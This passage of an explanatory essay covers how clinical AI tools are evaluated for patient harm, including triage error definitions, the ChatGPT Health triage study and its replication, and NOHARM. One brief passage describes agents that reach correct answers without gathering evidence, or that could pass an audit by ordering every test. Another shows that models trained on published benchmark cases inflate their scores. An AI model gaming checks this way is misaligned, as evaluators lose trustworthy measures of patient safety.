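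If the patients without a full case review were similar to the rest, a little under 1% of all patients would have come to some harm, mostly from late treatment. Evans and colleagues conclude that the tool may be more suitable for adoption than its error rate suggests, which seems fair. But the estimate for major harm is very uncertain, because one case in 129 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4% of patients with a miss.

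Their procedure also lacked some of the safeguards above. The pathology reviewers knew the original diagnosis, and Simon Graham, first author of the paper that introduced IGUANA, was among the investigators. The team counted two patients as unharmed partly because their symptoms went away, which nobody could have known when the tool made its error. They didn't rate the tool's false alarms, reasoning that a pathologist would review those slides and correct the errors.

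They also did not measure what pathologists working without the tool would have missed. Evans and Snead (2024), in *Understanding the errors made by artificial intelligence algorithms in histopathology*, cite a review of 116 studies in which a second pathologist disagreed with the first report in a median of 18.3% of cases, and seriously in 5.9%. Comparing IGUANA's 7.9% with those figures would mean very little, because the review found 81 different definitions of a major discrepancy.

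### Rating harm from a blood culture tool, step by step

A team can also settle its rating rules before it has any results. Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, did this for a model that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will grow bacteria. If the predicted probability is below 5%, the tool advises against taking the culture. The danger is that doctors skip a culture that would have been positive. The protocol has seven steps:

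1. Run the model on the records of all adults who visited the emergency department of St Antonius Hospital in the Netherlands between January 2018 and July 2023.
2. Select the patients whose culture was positive although the model gave a probability below 5%.
3. Remove cultures that the records mark as contaminated, since the model was right about those.
4. Check the remaining records by hand and remove patients for whom doctors would not use the tool, such as those with suspected endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining.
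5. Have two reviewers separately answer nine questions about each case. Three concern antibiotics (a wrong initial choice, a wrong narrow-spectrum drug, too short a course), one concerns needless tests, and three concern missed admissions, extra days in hospital and worse outcomes. The last two ask about overall harm and cost. Each question has three possible answers, none of them neutral, so reviewers can't default to "undecided".
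6. Calculate how often the reviewers agree, along with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that covers the first seven questions together.
7. Let the two reviewers settle small differences. If they gave opposite answers to more than two questions, or cannot agree, two independent specialists decide.

Reviewers need to read only about 0.6% of cases, because about 11% of cultures in earlier data were positive and the model missed fewer than 5% of those. Before finalizing the questionnaire, two experts each tried it on ten cases to check that the questions were clear.

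Rating harm is still hard because doctors did take these cultures and could act on the results. The raters must imagine how each patient would have been treated without a culture. They also know that every culture was positive, so hindsight may bias their ratings. One of the two raters, Schinkel, helped develop the model. The protocol is meant to help the hospital decide whether to reject the tool, but it sets no level of harm at which the hospital would do so.

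It also leaves out the harms of overdiagnosis and overtreatment, some of which the tool might prevent by avoiding needless cultures, so the result will estimate only the potential harm from missed infections. Schinkel and colleagues accept that only large randomised trials, which can measure outcomes such as treatment failure, can determine how much harm the tool does.

### Why under-triage ran from 2% to 17.2%

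Definitions can change a result as much as the choice of tool. Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed triage tools for primary care and found only four studies that had followed real patients prospectively. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%. All four studies tested rule-based tools or decision trees, so the results may not apply to machine learning or chatbots.

*Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage* (Chan, Lai and colleagues, 2021) reports the lowest figure, counting a case only if the tool told someone with an urgent problem to stay at home. *Triage Accuracy and the Safety of User-Initiated Symptom Assessment* (Liu, Kaila and Koskela, 2024) reports the highest, counting every patient the tool rated below the nurse's level, even by one step. *Self-triage for acute primary care via a smartphone application* (Verzantvoort, Teunis and colleagues, 2018) examines only whether the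 app and a nurse agreed that the patient should call a doctor. Both of the larger studies published enough detail for a recount.

| Study | What counts as under-triage | Patients | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Urgent problem, tool advises staying at home | 9 of 581 | 1.5% (reported as 2%) |
| Chan and colleagues, recounted | Any problem needing a clinician, tool advises staying at home | 32 of 581 | 5.5% |
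| Liu and colleagues | Any level below the nurse's | 151 of 877 | 17.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, narrower count | Nurse says urgent, tool says non-urgent or self-care | 21 of 877 | 2.4% |
| Verzantvoort and colleagues | Nurse says call a doctor, app says don't | 14 of 126 | 11% |

When only potentially dangerous cases are counted, the error rates are 2.4% for the Finnish tool that Liu and colleagues tested and 1.5% for the Canadian tool that Chan and colleagues tested. The published figures make the Finnish tool look about eleven times worse. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that Chan and colleagues' rate may be low because their definition counts only errors that could cause harm, and the recount supports this. The Finnish scale also has more levels, which gives more chances to be one step out. The choice of denominator matters too, since nine missed cases are 1.5% of all the Canadian patients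 but nearly 8% of the 116 with urgent problems.

Alamoudi and colleagues also recalculated the results of three of the studies using one threshold, which separated patients who should contact a professional from those who should manage at home. The pooled under-triage rate was 5.9% (confidence interval 0.8% to 32.6%), so the rate is still very uncertain even with a common definition.

None of the four studies reported a serious adverse event caused by the triage tool, but none assessed adverse events, and in three of them the advice had little chance of harming anyone. The Finnish patients saw a nurse straight after using the tool, and the investigators collected no medical records. The Canadian patients never saw the tool's advice. A nurse telephoned the 126 Dutch patients, and the investigators asked what users intended to do but didn't measure what they did. A panel reviewed the 21 potentially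 unsafe Finnish cases and found no sign that patients had been in danger, but five of its nine members worked on the tool.

The absence of reported events means only that nobody involved noticed a catastrophe. Even proper follow-up could not have ruled out rare catastrophes. If investigators follow *n* patients and see no serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. For the 877 Finnish patients, that is roughly 1 in 290, which would mean many people harmed across a national service. The Canadian tool recognised all ten emergencies it encountered, but ten cases are too few to rule out that it misses as many as a quarter.

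### Harm that error counts miss

Two under-triaged patients count as two errors, even if one waits an extra ten minutes and the other an extra four hours. Evaluators of a triage tool should therefore record the length of each delay as well as the incorrect triage level. Needless tests can go uncounted because the final diagnosis is correct, as happened with IGUANA's false alarms, even though the patient may have had an invasive procedure or a week of worry.

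Over-triage also harms people whose own triage was correct. If a tool wrongly sends ten patients to acute beds in a shift and each occupies one for half an hour, the department loses five bed-hours. But a panel reading those ten patients' files will find nobody who was hurt. Verzantvoort and colleagues note that unnecessary consultations cause crowding, and the resulting pressure affects clinical outcomes. In the Finnish study, the tool over-triaged 29% of patients overall and 47% of those with respiratory infections.

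Whether over-triage adds to crowding depends on where patients would otherwise have gone. The Canadian tool wrongly recommended hospital to 76 of 281 emergency department patients, but all 281 were already there. If they had all followed its advice, 155 would have gone elsewhere. The tool also recommended hospital to 47 of 300 patients at family doctors' clinics, 20 of them unnecessarily. Counting errors makes the emergency department result look much worse, but only the 20 clinic patients would have made unnecessary extra visits.

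Some proposed scales go beyond physical injury. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) includes psychological harm, economic harm, and harm to a patient's autonomy, and uses a jury of language models in place of physicians. Using models would make rating thousands of answers much cheaper, but the jury may miss the same problems as the model it is rating.

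An acceptable average can also hide a group of patients for whom the tool works badly. None of the four triage studies compared accuracy between groups of patients. Liu and colleagues recorded neither age nor sex, and only one study recorded race or type of insurance. The other three studies had at least age and sex, so they could have made a basic comparison without new data, although with so few missed cases the comparison might not have shown much.

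Even a comparison between groups can mislead if the reference standard is biased. Plaum and colleagues gave doctors a written case of abdominal pain and varied only the patient's sex and medical history. Doctors ordered an ultrasound for 94% of patients with a physical condition or no relevant history, but for only 75% of those with a functional disorder such as irritable bowel syndrome or fibromyalgia. If doctors like these set the reference standard, a triage tool that rates patients with fibromyalgia as less urgent than others with the same symptoms will score as correct. Checking the tool's ratings against later diagnoses and admissions would only partly help, because a patient whom nobody investigates may never get the diagnosis that would reveal the error.

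## Stress-testing the model on its own

When Chan and colleagues tested a Canadian symptom checker with 581 patients, only ten were emergencies. A stress test can include more because evaluators assemble the dangerous cases themselves.

### Building the test

For the hospital's triage tool, evaluators might start from the dangerous errors on their pathway map and collect many different cases that could trigger each one, however rarely the department sees them. They could include a hundred heart attacks without chest pain and fifty cases of sepsis with a normal temperature. The set also needs textbook emergencies, so that evaluators can tell whether the tool misses heart attacks in general or only the unusual ones. It should include trivial complaints too, because otherwise a tool that put everybody at level 2 would look excellent.

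Cases can come from real records or from a clinician's imagination. For the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues had three physicians sample from a pool of 4,356 real questions, pick 149 with enough detail and clinical significance, and change details that might identify a patient. The final set has 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, all approved by specialists. Real questions keep the gaps and distractions of ordinary practice, which invented cases tend to lack. But a hospital may have to invent a case if it has no record of the danger it wants to test.

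Clinicians should settle the correct answers before anyone runs the model. They should be able to accept two answers when both are reasonable, because otherwise a defensible answer counts as an error. In NOHARM, three raters judged each action without seeing one another's ratings. An error counted as severe only if all three rated it severe, and otherwise it dropped one level. This makes the benchmark's severe-harm figures fairly conservative.

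To find out why a tool fails, evaluators change one detail of a case and leave the rest alone. The triage tool uses the patient's mode of arrival, so they might run the record of the woman with the jaw ache once as a walk-in and once as an ambulance arrival. If her level changes from 4 to 2, the tool is relying heavily on how she arrived. Evaluators can also make changes that should not alter the right advice. Specialists picked ten of these for each NOHARM case, such as an extra item in the medical history, and every model did worse on the altered versions.

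Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators need to run each case more than once. A fault that occurs in one run in ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once in five runs, and an 88% chance in twenty. But repeats and altered versions aren't new cases. If the answers to one case tend to agree, they carry less information than the same number of answers to separate cases:

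**effective number of cases = responses / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]**

Here *m* is the number of responses per case. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is 1 if responses to the same case are identical and 0 if they are no more alike than responses to different cases. NOHARM has 1,100 items, 11 for each case, and Wu and colleagues found correlations between 0.5 and 0.85. The 1,100 items therefore give as much information as about 116 to 183 separate cases.

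Evaluators should then report the errors separately for each level of urgency, and weight them by severity if they want a single score.

### What the results are good for

A stress test lets a hospital see how its tool handles dangers its staff might meet once a year. The paired cases can show which detail of the record sets off an error, so the developer knows where to look. When a new version arrives, the hospital can rerun the old cases and read the ones where the answer changed.

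Comparisons between versions are fair only if the developer hasn't trained the model on the test. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the other 70% private. They gave two models the published cases and answers, one through its prompt and the other through training. Both scored almost perfectly on the published cases but not on the private ones, so a similar gap in another model would probably mean its developer had done the same. None of the models in their main results had such a gap.

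A stress test still can't show how often the model would cause harm in use, because that also depends on how common each kind of case is and how many errors someone catches.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot that answers the public's health questions without clinician review. A team at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York started testing it two days later, and *Nature Medicine* published the results on 23 February.

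*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test built on 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers wrote each scenario in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results, which made 60 vignettes. They ran every vignette under 16 conditions, covering all combinations of four two-way factors: the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made care hard to reach. This produced 960 responses, each of which can be compared with the response to a prompt that differs in only one factor, such as whether a relative played down the symptoms.

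The prompt required a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency room now. The chatbot had to use only the information in the message and pick a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three of the study's authors, all physicians, set the correct levels from medical guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90, although one of them had compiled the guideline evidence that all three used. The table shows results for the half of the scenarios where they accepted only one level.

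| Correct advice | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency room now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Overall, the chatbot was right in 66% of these responses and under-triaged only 9%. But in 33 of the 64 emergency responses, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Some news accounts got the figures wrong. TechTarget's *First study of ChatGPT Health questions triage efficacy* reported the chatbot's success rates, 35% for non-urgent cases and 48% for emergencies, as failure rates.

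The 64 emergency responses come from only two scenarios. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, in 5 of 32. Even if the correlation between responses to the same scenario were only 0.5, the 64 responses would provide about as much information as four independent cases.

One reviewer objected to the small number of emergencies, according to the journal's peer review file. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded by testing four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the wall of the aorta. The chatbot told the patient to go to the emergency room all 128 times. They ran these extra tests on 27 January, more than two weeks after the main test, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

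The chatbot under-triaged in 17% of its responses across all six emergencies. That is no better than 52% as an estimate for emergencies in general, because both figures depend on which scenarios the team wrote. The same reviewer said that 960 responses made the test look larger than it was, because most of the variations hardly changed the chatbot's advice.

The written explanations are more useful than the percentage. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times, and one version of the case included a raised level of carbon dioxide in the blood. In one answer, the chatbot correctly identified this as an early sign of poor breathing, but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the diabetic case, it named the condition but still advised waiting. The errors seem to lie in judging urgency rather than in medical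 knowledge. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the chatbot recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger depends on how an illness will progress. Two scenarios are weak evidence for a general rule, but they suggest what developers should test next.

The chatbot's confidence ratings would not have helped anyone spot the errors. They averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and even that small gap seems to have come from some scenarios being harder than others.

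### Relatives who play down symptoms, and suicide alerts

The chatbot changed its advice more often when the message mentioned that friends or family had minimised the symptoms, but only in scenarios where the physicians accepted two levels. In those scenarios, its advice differed from its baseline answer in 32 of 240 responses with the remark and 8 of 240 without it. After adjustment for differences between scenarios, the odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

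Of those 40 changed answers, 21 (just over half) were less urgent than the baseline. Eight of the 40 were to prompts without the remark, so between 13 and 21 of the other 32 were less urgent. The remark clearly made the advice less stable, but the evidence that it made the advice less urgent is much weaker. Only 3 of the 480 responses to these scenarios fell below the lower acceptable level. In scenarios where the physicians accepted only one level, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark than without it, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

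Race and gender had no statistically significant effect. This doesn't show that the chatbot treats people equally, because the confidence interval for Black patients' odds of under-triage ran from about half to seven and a half times the odds for white patients.

The team also checked whether the product displayed its suicide alert, a banner that links to the US 988 crisis line. In one of the original scenarios, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only symptoms and history, but in none when the team added normal laboratory results. The team then wrote five more scenarios, bringing the total to seven scenarios, 14 vignettes and 224 responses. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses and never appeared for ten of the vignettes.

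Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, says in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts support a weaker claim, that the alerts were unreliable. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, 23 of 96 to people with active thoughts but no method, and 2 of 32 to someone with only passive thoughts. All 23 in the middle group came from one scenario. In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that they found no systematic relationship between the banner and severity. This unreliability is alarming, but seven scenarios can't show that the alerts worked backwards. The team counted only the banner, which is separate from the chatbot's written answer, so the problem may need to be fixed outside the language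 model.

### OpenAI's reply

According to Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, OpenAI said it welcomed independent research but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. It added that it continuously updates the model. In a fuller version of the reply, reported by Medical Economics, OpenAI said that it designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users answer follow-up questions, that only a limited number of people had access to it, and that it was still improving the product's safety before a wider release. OpenAI had also said in a news release that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026).

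The point about follow-up questions is fair, since the prompt ruled them out. The disclaimer is less convincing, because OpenAI had also advertised that the product could recommend how urgently users should follow up with a clinician, and a frightened user will probably treat such a recommendation as triage.

It is also unclear how many people could have received bad advice. Mount Sinai said about 40 million people were using ChatGPT Health every day. TechTarget gives the same number for people who use ChatGPT for any health purpose, which fits better with OpenAI's claim that few had access to the new product. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reports that OpenAI has since announced "Health in ChatGPT", a dedicated space for sharing medical records, and the January results may not apply to it.

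### Did the exam format cause the failures?

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that the prompt produced much of the apparent danger. They wrote 17 scenarios, including an asthma attack and a case of diabetic ketoacidosis, and gave them to five leading models. One set of prompts copied the exam-style instructions, including the requirement to choose a lettered answer. The other set contained messages a patient might type, with no instructions on how to answer. They ran each prompt five times on each model. The models were right 63.6% of the time with the exam-style prompts and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

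A separate experiment on the asthma case gave each model the same clinical details 50 times. The model had to answer with a letter in 25 of those runs and could answer in its own words in the other 25.

| Model | Exam-style, all scenarios | Patient-style, all scenarios | Asthma correct, forced letter | Asthma correct, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 64.1% | 68.2% | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
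| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.5% | 66.8% | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.4% | 71.8% | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.5% | 71.2% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.8% | 72.4% | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models usually chose a letter that meant too little urgency, but they recommended emergency care every time they could write freely. Scoring only the letters would have made Gemini 3.1 Pro look dangerous on this case.

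But the forced letter doesn't explain the overall improvement. The three models whose asthma answers it harmed gained very little from patient-style messages across all the scenarios, and one did slightly worse. The two Claude models gained 10 to 15 percentage points, although the forced letter made no difference to them on asthma. Some other feature of the prompts must have mattered more for those two.

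The replication has important limits. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not get ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general models instead. Their patient-style prompts were single messages, so they also didn't test the back-and-forth conversations that OpenAI describes. Two of the five models tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, also graded the free-text answers. The two graders agreed 94.7% of the time, but physicians might have read some answers differently. The exam-style answers were letters and needed no grader, so a lenient grader would have raised only the patient-style scores.

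They did try some of the original prompts, and the results didn't fully support either side. On the symptom-only asthma prompts, ChatGPT Health had under-triaged in 15 of 16 responses. GPT-5.2 got all 16 right while also being forced to answer with a letter, so the format can't be the whole explanation for ChatGPT Health's failure. Claude Opus got only 7 of the 16 right, even though it had been perfect on the replication's own asthma case.

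Fraile Navarro and colleagues also report that the models triaged ketoacidosis correctly in every trial, which is true only of their own scenarios. Claude Opus got 9 of 16 right on the original symptom-only prompts. Those prompts were also an odd choice for a replication, because ChatGPT Health had answered all 16 correctly and made its five ketoacidosis errors on the version with laboratory results.

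### What survives on each side

The critique is right about the headline figure of 52%, which comes from two scenarios and one prompt and is not an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested no other wording, and they suggest that the true rate is probably higher because real users give less complete information. But in their ketoacidosis results, the chatbot made errors only when it had more information, which counts against this explanation. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the rate could be higher or lower in real conversations, which seems right.

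The original finding about asthma holds up better. In the examples that Ramaswamy and colleagues published, the chatbot's written explanation matched the letter. In one, the chatbot wrote that the attack didn't appear immediately life-threatening but needed "prompt medical reassessment". So, at least in those answers, the chatbot didn't give good written advice alongside a wrong letter. The whole prompt, with its word limit and ban on questions, may still have led the chatbot to write something it wouldn't have written in an ordinary chat. The findings on suicide alerts also stand, because the replication didn't examine them.

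A better test would run the original scenarios on the product itself, both with the forced letter and in free conversation. Clinicians would then grade the advice without knowing which format it came from. The test would also need far more than two emergencies that are still developing.

### Harm from free-text advice in the NOHARM benchmark

In NOHARM, each model writes a free-text plan for the patient instead of choosing a lettered answer. An automated grader then compares the plan with the specialists' ratings of possible actions. The grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another (kappa 0.80 and 0.78, respectively). Wu and colleagues tested 45 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering. Their main results cover 20 of the models and all four tools.

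The share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Two models differed sharply on the case of a woman with advanced melanoma who wanted to continue treatment after a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to dampen the reaction, even though it warned that a second reaction might be worse.

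Most severe errors were less dramatic than this. Over 80% were omissions, and the share was even higher in weaker models. Strict grading may explain part of that share, because the grader often counted an action as missing if the plan only implied it. Many omissions of all severities concerned counselling and follow-up, which a physician might arrange without being told. Omissions can still be hard for a reviewer to catch, because a missing test, unlike a wrong drug, doesn't appear in the plan.

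As with the triage prompts, wording affected the results. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general models and made the clinical tools worse, although the clinical tools stayed ahead as a group. The combined score also depends on the weights of 1, 8 and 24 for mild, moderate and severe errors. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable at nearby values, so they don't measure how much worse a severe error is for a patient. Wu and colleagues also caution that the harm rates are not rates of real clinical events. The cases are mostly puzzling but low-urgency outpatient problems, so a model that does well on them could still be poor at emergency triage.

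Wu and colleagues also had models review other models' plans. This helped only if the last reviewer was a strong model. Scores were 2.6 percentage points higher when a model reviewed a different model's plan than when it reviewed its own, presumably because different models are less likely to miss the same errors.

### Physicians working with the model

The same project includes a randomised comparison of physicians with and without AI. Wu and colleagues recruited 101 US physicians in general fields such as internal, family and emergency medicine, and each wrote plans for six NOHARM cases. For two cases they could search the internet and medical references but not use AI, for two they had a chat window with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use anything they liked. The investigators varied the order, and the automated grader scored all 606 plans.

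Physicians scored higher with either GPT-5.4 or a free choice of tools than without AI. The gains were modest, and physicians with AI still scored below leading models working alone. Physicians who actually used AI did much better than those who didn't, but they chose whether to use it, so differences in skill or case difficulty may explain part of that gap.

Physicians who consulted GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had added everything it recommended, their plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice alone, so the physicians must have contributed useful actions that the model had missed.

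A hospital that looked only at GPT-5.4's own score would have expected more from it than these physicians got. The physicians also discarded good advice, though people usually worry more that reviewers will miss the model's errors. The scoring may exaggerate the loss, because it rewards complete written plans and a busy physician may do things she doesn't write down. The physicians also worked from written cases rather than with patients. The investigators planted no errors in GPT-5.4's advice, so the experiment doesn't measure how often physicians catch errors.

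## Checking intermediate decisions when the final answer is right

In the ChatGPT Health test, the researchers compared the single recommendation in each response with the correct level. But many clinical tools work in several steps, and an early step can go wrong without changing the final result. A test that scores only the final result counts such a case as a success.

How much an early error matters depends on whether anyone acts on the intermediate result. If nobody does, the error is harmless until something changes and the later steps no longer compensate for it. But if a tool advises on tests and treatment every day of a hospital stay, a patient may go two days without a drug she needs before the tool reaches the right diagnosis.

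### A triage tool with two steps

Suppose the hospital's triage tool first extracts a list of symptoms from the nurse's note, then uses that list and the vital signs to assign a level. The extraction step fails to recognise "SOB", a common abbreviation for shortness of breath. A man arrives with "SOB" in his note and a very low oxygen reading. His symptom list leaves out the breathlessness, but the tool still puts him at level 2 because of the oxygen reading.

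Software engineers have studied such faults for decades. *A dynamic failure model for performing propagation and infection analysis* (Voas, 1990) sets out three conditions that must all hold before a program fails: the program must execute the faulty code (execution), the fault must produce an incorrect internal state (infection), and that state must change the output (propagation). Voas named the resulting method after these conditions in *PIE* (1992).

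In the triage tool, execution means that the note contains "SOB". Infection means that breathlessness is missing from the list, which won't happen if the nurse also wrote "breathless" further down. Propagation means that the missing symptom changes the level. The chance that this fault gives a patient the wrong level is therefore:

**P(execution) × P(infection, given execution) × P(propagation, given infection)**

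In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 patients have "SOB" in their notes. Of those 200, 120 end up with an incomplete symptom list, and 6 of those 120 get the wrong level. An evaluator who checks only the levels sees six scattered errors and may not connect them, while checking the symptom lists would show 120 errors with an obvious pattern.

Voas and Miller, in *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, explain how to estimate each probability. Testers run the program on typical inputs and count how often it reaches a given line of code. They then alter that line and count how often the internal state changes. Finally, they stop the program partway, put a random value into one variable, let the program continue, and count how often the output changes. If the output changes in 3 of 10 runs, the estimated probability of propagation is 0.3.

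The last of these experiments is easy to run on the triage tool. Evaluators could take 200 correct symptom lists that include breathlessness, delete that symptom from each, and count how many of the triage levels change. If very few do, a test that checks only the final level will rarely detect errors about breathing, however many patients it includes.

Voas and Miller also warn that errors tend to disappear when a step turns many possible inputs into a few outputs. Triage is an extreme case, because a list that records 20 symptoms as present or absent can take over a million forms, but there are only five triage levels. They recommend that each part of a program reveal as much of its internal state as is practical. For the hospital, this would mean asking the developer to save every symptom list, and perhaps to show it to the nurse. Checking these steps is harder with a language model that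 reads the note and assigns a level in one step. Evaluators can ask such a model to list the symptoms first, but they can't be sure that it bases the level on that list.

### How often errors disappear before the output

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple example. A program should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after dividing by 4, but a programmer has written "multiply by 3" instead of "add 2". If the input is 5, the program gets 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output is correct. If the input is 4, it gets 12 instead of 6 and outputs 0 instead of 2.

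They then compared faulty and corrected versions of real programs. The rate at which errors disappeared was 0% across 386 real bugs when they checked the output of the small unit of code containing the fault, and 11.4% when they checked only the output of the whole program. The second figure is weak evidence about the rate in a clinical tool, because it comes from 132 bugs in a single program that compresses JavaScript code. Earlier studies had found rates of up to 78%. Checking only the final output should still miss more errors in other systems, because an error that a later step has erased can't be detected further downstream.

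*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) points out that hidden defects make a program look more reliable than it is and may surface after unrelated changes to the code. Suppose the hospital buys new monitors that send oxygen readings a few minutes late. The extraction step is unchanged, but the level now depends much more on the symptom list. If the share of incomplete lists that lead to a wrong level rises from 5% to 40%, wrong levels rise from 6 to 48 per 1,000 patients. Staff would probably look for the cause in the monitors first.

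Something similar happened with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. According to *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, an older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error that was implicated in the deaths in Tyler, Texas, but its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-25 relied on software for protection. *Therac-25 software development and design* reports that the manufacturer did little testing of the software on its own and mostly tested the whole system. More separate testing might not have found this error, but years of safe use of the older machine were poor evidence that its software was sound.

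A triage nurse can have the same effect as those interlocks. If she always asks about breathing, the hospital may not notice the fault in the extraction step until it moves the tool to an online check-in page with no nurse.

An AI system may also reach the right answer by guessing. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) describes two AI agents that choose the same final action, one after gathering the necessary evidence and the other by luck or from a fixed habit. For example, an agent may need to check a patient's kidney function before renewing a prescription. An agent that skips the check will usually be right, but it will wrongly renew the prescription for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The paper recommends auditing whether an agent obtained the findings that justify its decision and whether it committed too early. It also suggests checking for needless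 tests in harmless cases, since an agent could otherwise do well on the audit by ordering every test.

### Replaying 300 cases in stages

Chen and colleagues studied intermediate decisions that would affect a patient directly if staff followed them. They replayed 300 cases in stages and asked AI systems what to do at each stage. The cases were 96 admissions to the cardiology department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 cardiology admissions from MIMIC-IV (a database of US hospital records), and 108 written teaching cases from the public benchmark ASCENT.

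The system made its first decision at admission and another on each later day that brought new results. Each time, it saw only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions. The researchers hid the real doctors' assessments and plans. The system had to give a working diagnosis and recommend tests, treatment and where the patient should go next. At the last decision, it also gave a final diagnosis.

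Raters scored every decision for clinical validity (acceptable, suboptimal but defensible, or unacceptable) and separately for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each decision received the score of its worst element, including any important omission, and counted as potentially unsafe if its harm score was 2 or 3. The two scores can differ, since a pointless blood test may be unacceptable but nearly harmless, and a reasonable treatment can still carry a real risk.

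A language model judge scored all the decisions. Because its harm ratings might differ from clinicians' ratings, three people with clinical backgrounds also scored each decision in a sample of 300 runs, where a run is one AI system working through one case. The median of their three scores was normally used, and a senior physician settled large disagreements. The sample deliberately included extra runs that the judge had flagged, so Chen and colleagues weighted each run by the number of runs it represented, and they call the results physician-calibrated.

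Both of their main rates include only runs that ended in an acceptable final diagnosis. The first is the share of those runs with at least one potentially unsafe decision along the way, and the second is the share with at least one unacceptable decision. A run counts once no matter how many such decisions it contains.

| | Chinese hospital | MIMIC-IV | ASCENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 96 | 96 | 108 |
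| AI systems tested | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Average decisions per case | 4.8 | 5.8 | 2.7 |
| Acceptable final diagnosis, but a potentially unsafe decision earlier | 55.2% | 76.2% | 39.6% |
| 95% confidence interval | 42.9–66.9% | 59.5–87.5% | 25.8–55.3% |
| Acceptable final diagnosis, but an unacceptable decision earlier | 24.8% | 51.0% | 24.3% |

Severe potential harm was less common, appearing in 11.3% of the Chinese hospital runs with an acceptable final diagnosis. The most common failure there was omitting a time-critical action (42%), followed by settling on a diagnosis too early (15%).

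At the Chinese hospital, 55.2% of these runs included a potentially unsafe decision but only 24.8% included an unacceptable one. So in at least 30 of every 55 runs with a potentially unsafe decision, the raters considered every decision defensible given what was known. Some of this potential harm is probably the ordinary risk of treating patients before the diagnosis is clear.

Longer cases also score worse on this kind of measure because they offer more chances to go wrong. A system with a 20% chance of an unsafe decision at each step would make at least one unsafe decision in 36% of two-step cases and 67% of five-step cases. This may partly explain why MIMIC-IV has the highest rate and ASCENT the lowest. But the result isn't only due to case length. When Chen and colleagues counted only the first two decision points at the Chinese hospital, 40.5% of the runs with an acceptable final diagnosis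 still had a potentially unsafe decision.

A hospital that compared only the final diagnoses would have picked the system with the riskier decisions, which may be the most useful finding for a buyer. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its successful runs were also more likely to include potential harm.

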